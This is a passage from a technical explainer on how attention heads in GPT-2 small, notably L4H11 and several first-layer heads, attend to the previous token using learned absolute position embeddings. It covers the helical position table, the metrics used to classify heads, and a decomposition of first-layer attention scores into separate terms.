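# How attention heads in GPT-2 small find the previous token from absolute positions

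## The problem: absolute positions in, relative attention out

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the four GPT-2 language models that OpenAI released in 2019. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, and punctuation marks) and predicts the next token. Like other transformers, the type of neural network used for nearly all current language models, it uses attention heads to move information between tokens. For each token, a head divides its attention among that token and the ones before it, and copies information from each in proportion to the attention it receives. Many heads in GPT-2 small give most of their attention to the token just before the current one, and researchers call these previous-token heads. Other heads, here called local heads, attend mainly to the last few tokens without focusing on any one of them.

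This behaviour needs explaining because GPT-2 small has no direct input for the distance between two tokens. Its input has a different learned vector for each absolute position, and a head has to use these vectors to attend from position 417 to position 416, for example. This is a question for mechanistic interpretability, which uses a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out what it computes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

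### From tokens to attention scores

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 heads in all. Each head works with vectors of 64 numbers, and the model's width is 12 × 64 = 768. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) labels this shape GPT2-12-12. A head's name gives its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so L4H11 is the last head of the fifth layer. The model accepts at most 1,024 tokens at a time.

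The vocabulary holds 50,257 tokens, each with its own learned vector of 768 numbers, the token embedding. A second set of learned vectors, the position table, has 1,024 rows, one for each place in the window. GPT-2 small adds the two. If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, the vector that enters the first layer is

$$x_i = e_{t_i} + p_i .$$

This sum is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. In each layer, the attention heads add their results first, then a feed-forward network (an MLP) that processes each position separately adds its own.

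Before a head reads the residual stream, the model applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, then rescales and shifts each number by learned constants. Everything except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, so *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) folds that part into the weights of the heads. This leaves $\hat{x}_i = x_i/\sigma(x_i)$ as the normalization step and doesn't change what the model computes.

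A head turns each $\hat{x}_i$ into a query and each $\hat{x}_j$ into a key:

$$q_i = \hat{x}_i W_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_j = \hat{x}_j W_K + b_K .$$

The query position $i$ is the token that attends, the key position $j$ is a token it may attend to, and the offset is $i-j$. The attention score is the dot product of query and key. Multiplied out, it has four terms:

$$s_{ij} = \hat{x}_i W_{QK}\,\hat{x}_j^{\top} + b_{QK}\,\hat{x}_j^{\top} + \hat{x}_i W_Q b_K^{\top} + b_Q b_K^{\top},$$

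where $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$ and $b_{QK} = b_Q W_K^{\top}$. The product $W_{QK}$, together with the biases, is the head's QK circuit. It settles where the head attends. What the head then copies depends on other weights, and Elhage and colleagues show that one can study the two separately.

Two steps turn scores into attention. The causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Softmax then converts the remaining scores in each row into positive weights that add up to one:

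$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/8)}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(s_{ij'}/8)} ,$$

the 8 being the square root of the head width. The last two terms of the score contain no $j$. They add the same constant to every score in the row, and that constant multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor and drops out. As Kamoda and colleagues point out, the key bias $b_K$ therefore has no effect whatever on attention, and anyone who analyses a head can discard it. The query bias does matter, because through $b_{QK}$ it raises or lowers the score of a key for all queries alike.

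So only differences between scores in the same row affect attention. For one key to get ten times the attention of another, its score must be higher by $8 \ln 10$, about 18. At query position 499 there are 500 keys. If 499 of them had equal scores, the remaining key's score would have to be about 50 higher for it to get half of the attention.

### No term for distance

Nothing in these formulas supplies $i-j$. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) notes that attention without position vectors is insensitive to token order, except through the mask. If the earlier tokens are shuffled, their attention weights move with them. The mask separates earlier tokens from later ones, but it doesn't distinguish near from far among the tokens it lets through.

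Some other designs build relative distance into the attention score. ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens. Rotary embeddings, which most recent models use, rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with position, so the angle between them depends on the offset. GPT-2 small had to learn some equivalent during training, using one fixed QK circuit per head that works as well for positions 417 and 416 as for 52 and 51.

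A head's queries and keys have only 64 numbers each, so the 1,024-by-1,024 grid of scores it can produce from the position vectors has a rank of at most 64. That rank is far too low for the head to set every score independently, so it cannot find the previous token by storing 1,023 separate pairs of positions. It has to use regularity in the position vectors or information that earlier layers have added to the residual stream.

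Later layers use the output of previous-token heads for induction, the continuation of a string that has already occurred. Suppose a text contains "violet kettle" and, some hundreds of tokens later, "violet" again. An induction head at the second "violet" attends to the earlier "kettle" and raises the probability that "kettle" comes next. But nothing in the embedding of "kettle" marks it as the word that followed "violet". Some head in an earlier layer must first have attended from "kettle" one token back and written the identity of "violet" into the residual stream at "kettle", where the induction head can use it in its keys. Elhage and colleagues found this two-step circuit in a small model with two layers and no MLPs, and it still worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics are of no use. The order of the layers in GPT-2 small is consistent with this circuit.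 *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists previous-token heads in layers 2 to 6 and induction heads in layers 5 to 7. Elhage and colleagues also mention a second possible route for models whose residual stream contains position vectors, as GPT-2's does. A head could find the earlier "violet" and copy its position, and a later head could then attend to the token after it. That route also needs arithmetic on positions, but the shift is one place forward instead of one place back.

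### The shape of the position table

The 1,024 rows of GPT-2 small's position table are 768-dimensional vectors that lie along a curve. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Plotted along the top three, the rows form a helix, with neighbouring positions next to each other. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) credits the observation to Scherlis in 2022 and Yedidia in 2023, and finds the same pattern in the model's intermediate layers. The first and last rows lie off the curve, and the helix looks frayed up to about position 100.

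Three directions account for roughly 90% of the variance in the table, but the remainder also has structure. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry* shows a clear positional pattern in every pairing of the top six components, although its plots use vectors averaged over several layers, not the raw table. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2023) averaged GPT-2's residual stream over thousands of texts to isolate the effect of position, and estimated the rank of the result at between 11 and 12 across layers. The "effective dimension" for position thus depends on how much one discards. Of the 768 dimensions, three are enough for the visible helix, and about a dozen cover the part that stands out statistically.

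Although the model simply adds the position and token vectors, a head can tell them apart, seemingly because they occupy different directions. *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) reports that the cosine between a token embedding and a position vector never exceeds 0.15, and that this maximum belongs to an anomalous "glitch token". In Song and Zhong's averages, the cosine between the position part and the part specific to a text is about 0.04 to 0.05. These low cosines are weak evidence, since two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine of around 0.04 in size anyway. Comparing the two sets as a whole gives better evidence, because the thirty or so directions that carry nearly all of the position table are mostly those along which the token embeddings vary least. Adding the vectors is therefore almost as good as storing them side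 by side, and a QK circuit can read position with little interference from the token's identity.

Length is regular as well. According to Gibson, the norms of the position vectors vary only moderately after about the first 100 positions, in GPT-2 small and in the medium and large versions. Kamoda and colleagues likewise found the variance of the vectors constant at most positions. This has a practical consequence for LayerNorm, which divides the whole sum $e_t + p_i$ by a single number. In general that number depends on both token and position, so the same word would contribute more strongly at some places than at others. If the two vectors are close to orthogonal and $|p_i|$ is close to a constant $C$, however,

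$$|e_t + p_i| \approx \sqrt{|e_t|^2 + |p_i|^2} \approx \sqrt{|e_t|^2 + C^2},$$

and position drops out of the divisor. The token remains in it. A token with a long embedding still shrinks the position signal that it travels with, so the separation between content and position is good without being complete.

The last property is that the similarity between two position vectors falls and then rises again in a smooth wave as the positions move apart, rather than falling steadily. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, computed the cosine similarity of every pair of rows in the GPT-2 tables and averaged by distance. A helix would produce this pattern, since a point one full turn away is closer than a point half a turn away.

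Luo and Love ran the same calculation on other models that learn their position vectors, among them Meta's OPT and Galactica, and the wave is far from universal:

| Model | Training text | Similarity as distance grows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all four sizes | web pages | strong periodic wave |
| OPT 350M | general text | periodic, much like GPT-2 |
| OPT 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B | general text | periodic structure lost |
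| Galactica 125M, 1.3B | academic papers | periodic |
| Galactica 6.7B | academic papers | closer to a simple decline |
| CodeParrot 110M | Python code | periodic, in a pattern unlike GPT-2's |
| CodeParrot 1.5B | Python code | unlike both CodeParrot 110M and GPT-2 of the same size |
| GPT-2 small's design, retrained | neuroscience articles | weak decline up to 450 tokens, a dip below zero, then back to zero |

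The training text evidently has a good deal to do with these differences. CodeParrot and the neuroscience models share GPT-2's architecture but have different tables, while five GPT-2 models that a Stanford group retrained on an open imitation of the original web text all have helices, though less regular ones with more loops. The amount of training may also differ between these models. Size does not explain the differences, since OPT has the wave at 350M parameters but not at 125M or 1.3B.

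### Why a helix?

There is no settled answer. Several explanations are in circulation, and all of them are conjectures as far as GPT-2's table is concerned.

Training tends to keep weights from growing large, but the embeddings of 1,024 positions must stay far enough apart to be distinguishable. The curve through them is therefore long, and to stay near the origin it has to bend, like a long rope coiled to fit in a small box.

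LayerNorm gives a second reason to avoid a straight line. If the table encoded position as distance along a ray from the origin, dividing by the length of the vector would erase much of the difference between positions 100 and 200, because their vectors point the same way. The division preserves direction, which favours curves on the surface of a sphere, the simplest of which is a circle. A single circle becomes crowded with 1,024 points, but a path that winds round several times while drifting in a third direction keeps them apart. The stable norms that Gibson measured fit this account, but would also fit many other curves on a sphere.

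The explanation with the most direct bearing on previous-token heads comes from a remark by Elhage and colleagues. When position vectors are sinusoidal, a shift in position is the same thing as a rotation. Take a single circular component, $p_i = (\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$. The vector for position $i-1$ is the vector for $i$ turned back through the angle $\omega$, and that is the same turn for every $i$. If the QK circuit applies this rotation to the query, the score becomes

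$$p_i W_{QK}\, p_j^{\top} = \cos\big(\omega (i - j - 1)\big),$$

which depends on the offset alone and is highest at $i-j=1$. One fixed matrix would then express "one back" everywhere in the window. A straight line cannot do this. If the keys lie at $a + jb$, the score for any query is a constant plus $j$ times another constant, so it can only rise or fall along the text and can never peak at a chosen place in the middle.

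A different line of thought looks to language itself. Song and Zhong prove that smoothness is enough to produce the low-dimensional, wavy shape. Let $G$ be the table of cosines between the position vectors for $T$ positions, and let $F_{\le k}$ hold the $k$ slowest cosine waves. For any $k$ up to $T$ and any $m$ there is a $k \times k$ matrix $B$ such that

$$\frac{1}{T}\left\| G - F_{\le k}B\,(F_{\le k}B)^{\top} \right\| \;\le\; \frac{6}{(8k)^m}\,\max\left|\Delta^{(m,m)}\tilde{G}\right| .$$

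The right-hand side measures how abruptly $G$ changes from one entry to the next ($\tilde G$ is $G$ mirrored at its edges, and $\Delta^{(m,m)}$ is a repeated difference between neighbouring entries). When $G$ changes gradually, a few low-frequency waves reproduce it almost perfectly. The theorem doesn't explain why $G$ is smooth. Song and Zhong attribute the smoothness to natural language, and as evidence they show that it can fail in small transformers trained on written-out addition.

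Neighbouring positions in a text play nearly the same role, and the relationship between two words depends mostly on how far apart they are. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar idea for word embeddings. How often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them, and it follows from this symmetry that each principal component of the months' embeddings is a sine or cosine of the time of year. For an open-ended series such as historical years, the same reasoning gives a rippled curve instead of a closed loop. The proof is about which words occur together, so it doesn't cover GPT-2's position embeddings, although they are analogous in that positions in a window also form an open-ended series.

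Most of these explanations have trouble accounting for differences between models. OPT-125M also has a learned table and LayerNorm, and would also benefit from shifts that act as rotations, yet its table lacks the periodic structure. Limited room, LayerNorm and rotation may explain why a helix is a good solution, but they don't explain why training produced one in GPT-2 and not in the similar OPT-125M. Luo and Love leave open whether the waves help at all or are an artefact of training.

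Even if the rotation account is right about the shape, it does not yet explain a previous-token head. In the formula above, the score at the correct key exceeds the score of its neighbours by only $1 - \cos \omega$. For a component that completes one turn in 1,000 tokens, this difference is about 0.00002. The previous token needs a lead of 18 to get ten times its neighbours' attention, so a head would have to multiply the difference by more than 900,000. For comparison, the token-to-token scores that Kamoda and colleagues computed for L0H1, a head in the first layer, run from about −47 to 127. A component that turned once every ten tokens would need a factor of only about 96, but it would give the tokens 11 and 21 places back the same score as the previous token. GPT-2's position vectors also contain little structure at such high frequencies. In Song and Zhong's analysis, the ten lowest frequencies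 account for 99.7% of the similarity structure among the vectors.

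## Deciding which heads count as previous-token or local heads

Most published accounts of GPT-2 small's previous-token heads include L4H11, but they have little else in common. They differ mostly because researchers measure attention to the previous token in different ways, so anyone explaining these heads has to choose a measurement first.

### Averaging the diagonals

On a text of $n$ tokens, a head's attention pattern is a square table with a row for each query position and a column for each key position. Cells with the same offset lie on the same diagonal. The main diagonal holds the attention that each token gives to itself, and the diagonal just below it holds the attention to the previous token. To score a head, one runs a set of prompts through the model, records the head's table for each prompt, and averages every diagonal:

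$$D_d = \frac{1}{n-d}\sum_{i=d}^{n-1} A_{i,\,i-d} .$$

Averaging again over the prompts gives one number per offset. The number for offset 1, $D_1$, is the previous-token score. On average, a head with $D_1 = 0.5$ puts half of its attention on the token just before the current one.

The loosest criterion counts any head for which $D_1$ is larger than every other $D_d$. In GPT-2 small, 69 of the 144 heads pass. This is too many to be useful, because $D_1$ can be the largest and still be small.

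The averaging itself also favours short offsets. Suppose a head ignores position and spreads its attention evenly over all tokens before the current one. In a 200-token text, its average attention is about 0.030 at offset 1 and 0.025 at offset 2. Offset 1 has the highest average, so the head counts as a previous-token head even though it puts only about 3% of its attention on the previous token. This happens because the first few query positions have few earlier tokens to share the attention, and only the averages for short offsets include those positions. Leaving out the first 50 query positions, for example, removes most of this effect.

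### What the other choices hide

Many heads give a large share of their attention to the first position whatever token is there, which researchers call an attention sink. This has little effect on most diagonal averages, because the first position is at a different offset in every row. If a head gives 60% of its attention to the first position throughout a 200-token text, that adds only 0.003 to $D_1$ and 0.006 to $D_{100}$. But the diagonal for offset 199 has a single cell, the last token's attention to the first, so its average is 0.6. Whether such a head passes the loose criterion therefore depends on whether the comparison includes the largest offsets. It's better to report the first position's share separately, along with the previous token's share of the remaining attention, $A_{i,i-1}/(1-A_{i,0})$.

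A stricter way to rank heads is to divide the largest diagonal average by the second largest. L4H11 has by far the highest ratio, about 100, while L3H3 has a ratio of about 2. The ratio compares only two diagonals, so a ratio of 2 does not mean that L3H3 gives two thirds of its attention to the previous token. A head that gives 30% to the previous token, 15% to the one before it and the remaining 55% to tokens scattered over the text also has a ratio of 2. This distinction hardly matters for L4H11, because it gives so little attention to tokens other than the previous one.

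Heads with different attention patterns can have the same mean score $D_1$. A score of 0.33 could come from a local head that divides its attention equally among the last three tokens, or from a head that gives a third to the previous token and the rest to the first position. It could also come from a head that puts all its attention on the previous token in one row out of three and none in the others. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the neighbouring diagonals and the spread from row to row.

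The choice of text also affects which heads qualify. In natural text, neighbouring tokens often belong together, so a head can attend to the previous token because of its content rather than its position. Kamoda and colleagues give the example of "sapiens", which GPT-2's tokenizer splits into "sap" and "iens". A head that attends from "iens" to "sap" to rebuild the word will score well on the previous-token measure even if it makes no use of position. Random tokens remove this confusion, so they are the better test of a positional mechanism. However, they are unlike anything the model saw in training, and the same token almost never appears twice in a row, so they can't be used to test how a head handles repeats. The usual random test has only 200 tokens, which leaves four fifths of the window untested. Kamoda and colleagues instead measured the first layer's heads on web text at query position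 500, which is further into the window but only one position.

### The published lists

Another way to find these heads is to start from a later part of the model and work out which earlier heads it depends on. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that first names Mary and John and then has John giving a drink to someone. The model nearly always prefers "Mary" to "John" as the last word. They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some are induction heads, which depend on an earlier head to pass information about the first "John" to the token after it. To find that earlier head, they used path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced what one head sends to the induction heads' keys with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. Then they measured how far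 the score of "Mary" fell relative to "John". Two heads, L4H11 and L2H2, had a marked effect.

Wang and colleagues also tested these two heads on sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once to make 200 tokens, and reported that they had the highest previous-token scores in the model. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* repeats this test on 128 sequences and gets a different order. L4H11 is first with 0.988, but L2H2 is fourth with 0.485, behind L3H7 and L6H8. The 2022 test drew its tokens from the whole vocabulary, while the 2026 test used roughly the 20,000 lowest token numbers, which are mostly common tokens. That difference might be enough to reorder heads whose scores are this close.

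L2H2 gives only half of its attention to the previous token, a middling score, but it evidently still carries a good part of the signal. With only the circuit's 26 heads working normally, "Mary" leads "John" by about 3.1 logits (the model's raw scores for the next token). Wang and colleagues found that the lead falls to 2.28 without L2H2, to 1.75 without L4H11 and to 1.31 without either. Path patching only finds the heads that matter to particular induction heads in one kind of sentence, so it would miss a previous-token head that serves some other purpose.

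*Measuring Affinity* labels its ten highest-scoring heads as previous-token heads, so its cut-off is a rank. The scores have no natural gap at that point, with the ninth and tenth heads at 0.339 and 0.330. The only large gap is below L4H11. A threshold from 0.54 to 0.98 would leave only L4H11, and a threshold of 0.4 would leave six heads. L3H3 is not in the top ten, although it is one of the leading heads when ranked by the ratio of diagonals. It must score below 0.330 on random tokens, but this is compatible with a ratio of 2, and it may attend to the previous token more on natural text. The same is true of L2H4.

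In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) study how much of a head's output can be predicted from the kinds of token in the text, without their order. They describe L0H7, L1H0, L2H3 and L2H5 as previous-token heads that always attend one position back. Their own measurements on repeated random sequences don't support "always", because the four heads put only 18% to 33% of their attention on the previous token. That is still well above the roughly 2.5% that even attention would produce in a 200-token text. They list these shares only for the 15 most predictable heads, so the absence of L4H11 and L3H3 from the list doesn't show whether those are previous-token heads.

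| Head | Share on previous token, random tokens | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L4H11 | 0.988 | path patching; highest ratio of diagonals |
| L3H7 | 0.533 | high ratio of diagonals |
| L6H8 | 0.490 | moves content in some set phrases |
| L2H2 | 0.485 | path patching; high ratio of diagonals |
| L5H6 | 0.422 | output overlaps with induction heads' keys |
| L3H2 | 0.408 | gives 0.197 to the current token |
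| L2H9 | 0.362 | labelled in the 2023 version of the path-patching study |
| L3H8 | 0.344 | |
| L2H5 | 0.339 | 0.33 in the second test |
| L3H6 | 0.330 | gives 0.192 to the current token |
| L2H3 | 0.30 | |
| L0H7 | 0.19 | |
| L1H0 | 0.18 | |

The first ten scores are from *Measuring Affinity* and the last three from Adler and colleagues. Only L2H5 has a score from both, and those two scores are nearly equal, which suggests that the tests are comparable.

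The choice of text can affect how a head is classified. L6H8 has the third-highest score on random tokens, but Adler and colleagues concluded that it moves content, because they found set phrases such as "to say the least" at the places in web text where its output was hardest to predict. Both descriptions could be right, since those places were the most extreme cases, and a head can attend one token back most of the time and do something else in a few constructions.

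The evidence for L4H11 is much stronger. *Measuring Affinity* also uses the weights alone to compare the directions each head writes to with the directions later heads read from, and finds that L4H11's output overlaps strongly with the keys of induction heads. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) breaks the output of the attention layers into many features, each active on few inputs, and classifies L4H11 as a previous-token head based on all the features examined for it. The same paper describes L3H2 and L3H6 by the words and phrases they respond to. That isn't strong evidence against them, because a head that copies the previous token also looks like a detector of particular words if you examine only its output.

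Local heads have been catalogued less thoroughly than previous-token heads and have no agreed threshold. The clearest case is L1H2. Adler and colleagues recorded how far back each head was attending from each query position. For L1H2, the median distance was one token, with a standard deviation of 2.0, so the loose diagonal criterion could easily count it as a previous-token head. L1H10, in the same layer, has a standard deviation of 70 on the same measure and is not local in any useful sense. L1H3, L1H8 and L2H7 attend to the first position in at least 90% of rows.

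### Would a retrained model have the same heads?

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary. If someone retrained GPT-2 small from a different random start, a head with the same sharp previous-token behaviour might appear in about the same layer, but there would be no reason to expect it at number 11.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how closely attention heads match across separately trained models. They trained ten models of GPT-2 small's size on 9 billion tokens of web text, five with the Adam optimizer and five with AdamW, a variant that handles weight decay differently. They computed each head's attention patterns on 100 prompts, then used cosine similarity to find the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other models trained the same way. A head's stability is the average similarity of these best matches.

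Heads in the early and late layers had close counterparts, while those in the middle layers were the least stable. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way up, which would be between layers 4 and 8 in GPT-2 small. AdamW made heads more stable with almost no change in prediction quality, and longer prompts made them less stable. The heads in layers 0 to 3 are therefore in a part of the model that tends to be stable, while L4H11 is at the edge of the least stable part.

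This is only indirect evidence about previous-token heads, since Bali and colleagues didn't sort heads by what they do. A layer's average can be low even if one of its heads recurs every time. They also found that heads in the same layer resemble each other more in early and late layers than in middle ones, which makes a good match easier to find there. Induction usually depends on some earlier head attending one token back, so previous-token heads of some kind probably appear in every retrained model that learns induction. We don't yet know whether one of them always dominates as L4H11 does. The weights of all ten retrained models are public, and computing $D_1$ for every head would largely answer this.

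### A working set of heads

On random tokens, only L4H11 and L3H7 give more than half of their attention to the previous token, and L3H7 barely does. L4H11 is so far ahead that it needs its own explanation.

Among the approximate heads of layers 1 to 3, L2H2 is the best example to study because it stands out in path patching, the ratio of diagonals and the random-token score. L3H7 and L3H2 have similar scores. L3H3 and L2H4 belong with them because of their diagonals, and L1H0 is worth including as an early, weak case. L2H5, L2H9, L3H6 and L3H8 are a useful check. They score about as well as some of the others, so an explanation that worked for L2H2 but failed for all four would be incomplete.

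L0H7 is the head to start with in the first layer, and L1H2 can represent the local heads. L5H6 and L6H8 are better left out despite their scores, because they come after L4H11 and may just be using what it has already written into the residual stream.

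## Reading the first layer's position preference from its weights

The first layer is the easiest place to explain why a head prefers nearby tokens, because attention has not yet moved any information between positions. The residual stream at position $i$ is still $e_{t_i} + p_i$, and both vectors come from the model's embedding tables. The weights are therefore enough to compute the score between any two tokens at any two positions, without running the model on a text. The main example here is L0H7, the first-layer head in the working set, and we contrast it with L0H1, for which the same calculation gives the wrong answer.

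### The six terms of a first-layer score

Without the parts that contain no $j$, the score of a key is

$$s_{ij} = \hat{x}_i W_{QK}\,\hat{x}_j^{\top} + b_{QK}\,\hat{x}_j^{\top}, \qquad \hat{x}_i = \frac{e_{t_i}+p_i}{\sigma_i} .$$

Kamoda and colleagues put the second expression into the first and multiply out. The product with $W_{QK}$ gives four terms and the product with $b_{QK}$ gives two:

$$s_{ij} = \underbrace{\frac{e_{t_i} W_{QK}\, e_{t_j}^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}}_{T^{ee}} + \underbrace{\frac{p_i W_{QK}\, p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}}_{T^{pp}} + \underbrace{\frac{p_i W_{QK}\, e_{t_j}^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}}_{T^{pe}} + \underbrace{\frac{e_{t_i} W_{QK}\, p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}}_{T^{ep}} + \underbrace{\frac{b_{QK}\, e_{t_j}^{\top}}{\sigma_j}}_{T^{e}} + \underbrace{\frac{b_{QK}\, p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j}}_{T^{p}} .$$

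As before, $e$ stands for a token embedding, $p$ for a row of the position table and $\sigma$ for LayerNorm's divisor, while $W_{QK}$ and $b_{QK}$ are the weight and bias parts of the head's QK circuit. The superscripts give the query side first and the key side second. The last two terms have only one letter because the bias takes the place of the query:

| Term | Query side | Key side |
|---|---|---|
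| $T^{ee}$ | token | token |
| $T^{pp}$ | position | position |
| $T^{pe}$ | position | token |
| $T^{ep}$ | token | position |
| $T^{e}$ | bias | token |
| $T^{p}$ | bias | position |

*Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*, a separate analysis of the same weights, counts 16 terms and keeps eight, while Kamoda and colleagues keep six. The numbers kept differ only because the separate analysis treats the constant that LayerNorm adds and the head's query bias as two items, which gives it four items on the query side (token, position and two biases) instead of three. Each of these contributes two terms, because only token and position affect attention on the key side.

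Only the three of the six terms that contain $p_j$ can favour a key because of its position. $T^{p}$ and $T^{pp}$ do this regardless of the tokens, except that the tokens affect the divisors. $T^{ep}$ depends on which token is attending.

### A straight line and a wave

The bias term $T^{p}$ has one value for each key position and doesn't depend on the query position at all. Kamoda and colleagues plot it for L0H7 and L0H1, and in both heads it rises almost linearly along nearly the whole window. Suppose it is exactly linear, $a + cj$ with $c$ positive. For a query at position $i$,

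$$a + cj = (a + ci) - c\,(i-j) .$$

The part in brackets is the same for every key in the row, so softmax removes it. This leaves a penalty of $c$ for each token of distance, the same rule that ALiBi builds in. A straight line can't peak at a chosen place in the middle of a text, but the causal mask cuts it off at the query position, so the highest score is always there. A term that is identical for every query can therefore make every query favor recent tokens.

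*Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* plots the bias term for all twelve first-layer heads, and most have this upward slope. The slope is steepest in L0H3 and L0H7 and slightly less steep in L0H4. L0H5 is the exception, with a bias term that favours the first position.

The position–position term $T^{pp}$ has a different value for each pair of positions. At query position 500, its curve over the earlier keys oscillates in both L0H7 and L0H1, and it is high for keys close to the query.

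Both shapes come from the position table. Each of its 768 columns shows how one coordinate of the residual stream changes with position. According to the same separate analysis, some of the 60 columns with the largest values are nearly straight lines, and the others are close to sine waves that repeat every 512 tokens, half the window. The phases of these waves are spread almost evenly over the cycle. The first ten or so positions often deviate from these shapes.

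The line appears in the bias term because later keys are nearer for every query, so a constant on the query side is enough to use it. The wave appears in the position–position term because a fixed mixture of waves would favour the same absolute positions for every query. To measure distance with a wave, the head has to compare the query's phase with the key's. Because the phases are spread evenly, these comparisons can add up to a cosine of the offset, as in the rotation described earlier, and the QK circuit can shift the cosine's peak away from offset zero.

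L0H0 seems to do this. At query position 500, its position–position term is about 3 higher around key position 150 than for the last couple of tokens. If the wave repeats every 512 tokens, its next peak would be near position 662, beyond the query, where the mask hides it. The keys just before position 500 would then lie on the rising side of that peak, so the wave would make the slope steeper there. *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* also describes the term as an addition to the bias slope that works only for recent positions.

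The bias term favours position 500 over position 150 by more than 20, which outweighs the wave's preference for position 150. When Kamoda and colleagues add $T^{p}$ and $T^{pp}$ and apply softmax, the waves almost disappear and attention falls on the nearest tokens.

Larger weights in the bias term alone could produce the same slope, so it isn't obvious why the model would use two terms. The separate analysis suggests that training strengthens every independent way of reducing the error, as long as the side effects are harmless. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on these heads.

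### Does the prediction hold on real text?

Kamoda and colleagues compared the prediction with the model's actual attention at query position 500 on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages modeled on GPT-2's training data. The prediction fits well for L0H7, and the observed attention is also highest on the nearest tokens.

L0H1's position terms predict attention spread over recent tokens, but in real text the head attends mostly to the current token. The cause is the token–token term $T^{ee}$, which can exceed 100 in this head when the query and key tokens are identical, whereas $T^{pp}$ stays between about −40 and 0 over most positions. A key whose score is 100 higher than another's gets $e^{12.5}$, or roughly 270,000, times as much attention. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* lists L0H1 as a duplicate-token head, meaning one that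 attends to other occurrences of the current token. Such a head always has at least one match, because the current token matches itself. When there are several copies, the positional slope still favours the most recent one.

So a correct account of a head's position terms can still give a wrong account of its attention. Before trusting the position terms, one has to know how large the other four are. Kamoda and colleagues tested this by removing one term at a time. For each query position they subtracted the term from all the scores in the row, applied softmax again, and compared the new attention $A'$ with the original $A$ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

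$$c_i = \sum_{j \le i} A'_{ij} \ln \frac{A'_{ij}}{A_{ij}} .$$

This is zero if the term makes no difference, and it grows as the two patterns differ more. The three terms already discussed, $T^{ee}$, $T^{p}$ and $T^{pp}$, had relatively large effects, as did $T^{e}$, a fixed preference for some tokens over others. The two mixed terms, $T^{pe}$ and $T^{ep}$, had smaller effects.

This test is better at showing that a term can be ignored than at ranking the important terms. The formula gives most weight to tokens that gain attention after having had almost none. Removing a recency slope shifts attention to hundreds of distant tokens that had almost none, so the test makes position terms look large in a local head. The effects also don't add up to a total, because the effect of removing one term depends on which others are still present.

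The small effect of $T^{ep}$ agrees with *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*, which plots this term for individual query tokens. In L0H0, most tokens produce a curve much smaller than the other position terms. The tokens with a larger effect mainly make the slope steeper or shallower. Even the most extreme tokens preserve the overall shape, as they do in every other first-layer head except L0H5.

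A more drastic test removes a head's ability to respond to the text. Thornton (2026), in *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, averaged each head's attention over four texts, in windows of 64 tokens, and measured how closely the average depended on offset alone. Seven heads in GPT-2 small passed the threshold, including L0H1, L0H3, L0H4 and L0H5. Thornton then replaced their attention with a fixed pattern that had one value for each offset. Replacing the six clearest cases raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, by only 0.3%. Also replacing L0H4, a borderline case, brought the increase to 2.5%.

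The result fits a positional account of L0H3 but doesn't prove it, because heads that depend on content can pass the same test. In a control experiment, Thornton replaced the attention of seven strongly content-dependent heads with each head's average, and perplexity didn't rise. The list also includes L0H1, probably because attending to the current token counts as a pattern that depends only on offset. It leaves out L0H7, even though the position terms predict that head's average attention well. L0H7 also responds strongly to particular words, and averaging over four texts may not remove their influence.

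### Positional kernels

The sum $T^{p} + T^{pp}$ leaves out $T^{ep}$, the third term that depends on the key's position. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, gives a definition that includes it. The method is to look at one row of attention at a time. In the first layer, the query vector $q_i$ depends only on the current token and its position, so within a row it is fixed. The remaining task is to split each key into a part for position and a part for content:

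$$k_j \approx P_j + E_{t_j} .$$

Softmax exponentiates the scores, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q_i k_j^{\top}}{8}\right) \approx \exp\!\left(\frac{q_i P_j^{\top}}{8}\right) \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{q_i E_{t_j}^{\top}}{8}\right) .$$

Let $c_{ij}$ stand for the second factor, the content weight. Dividing the first factor by its sum over the row gives the positional kernel:

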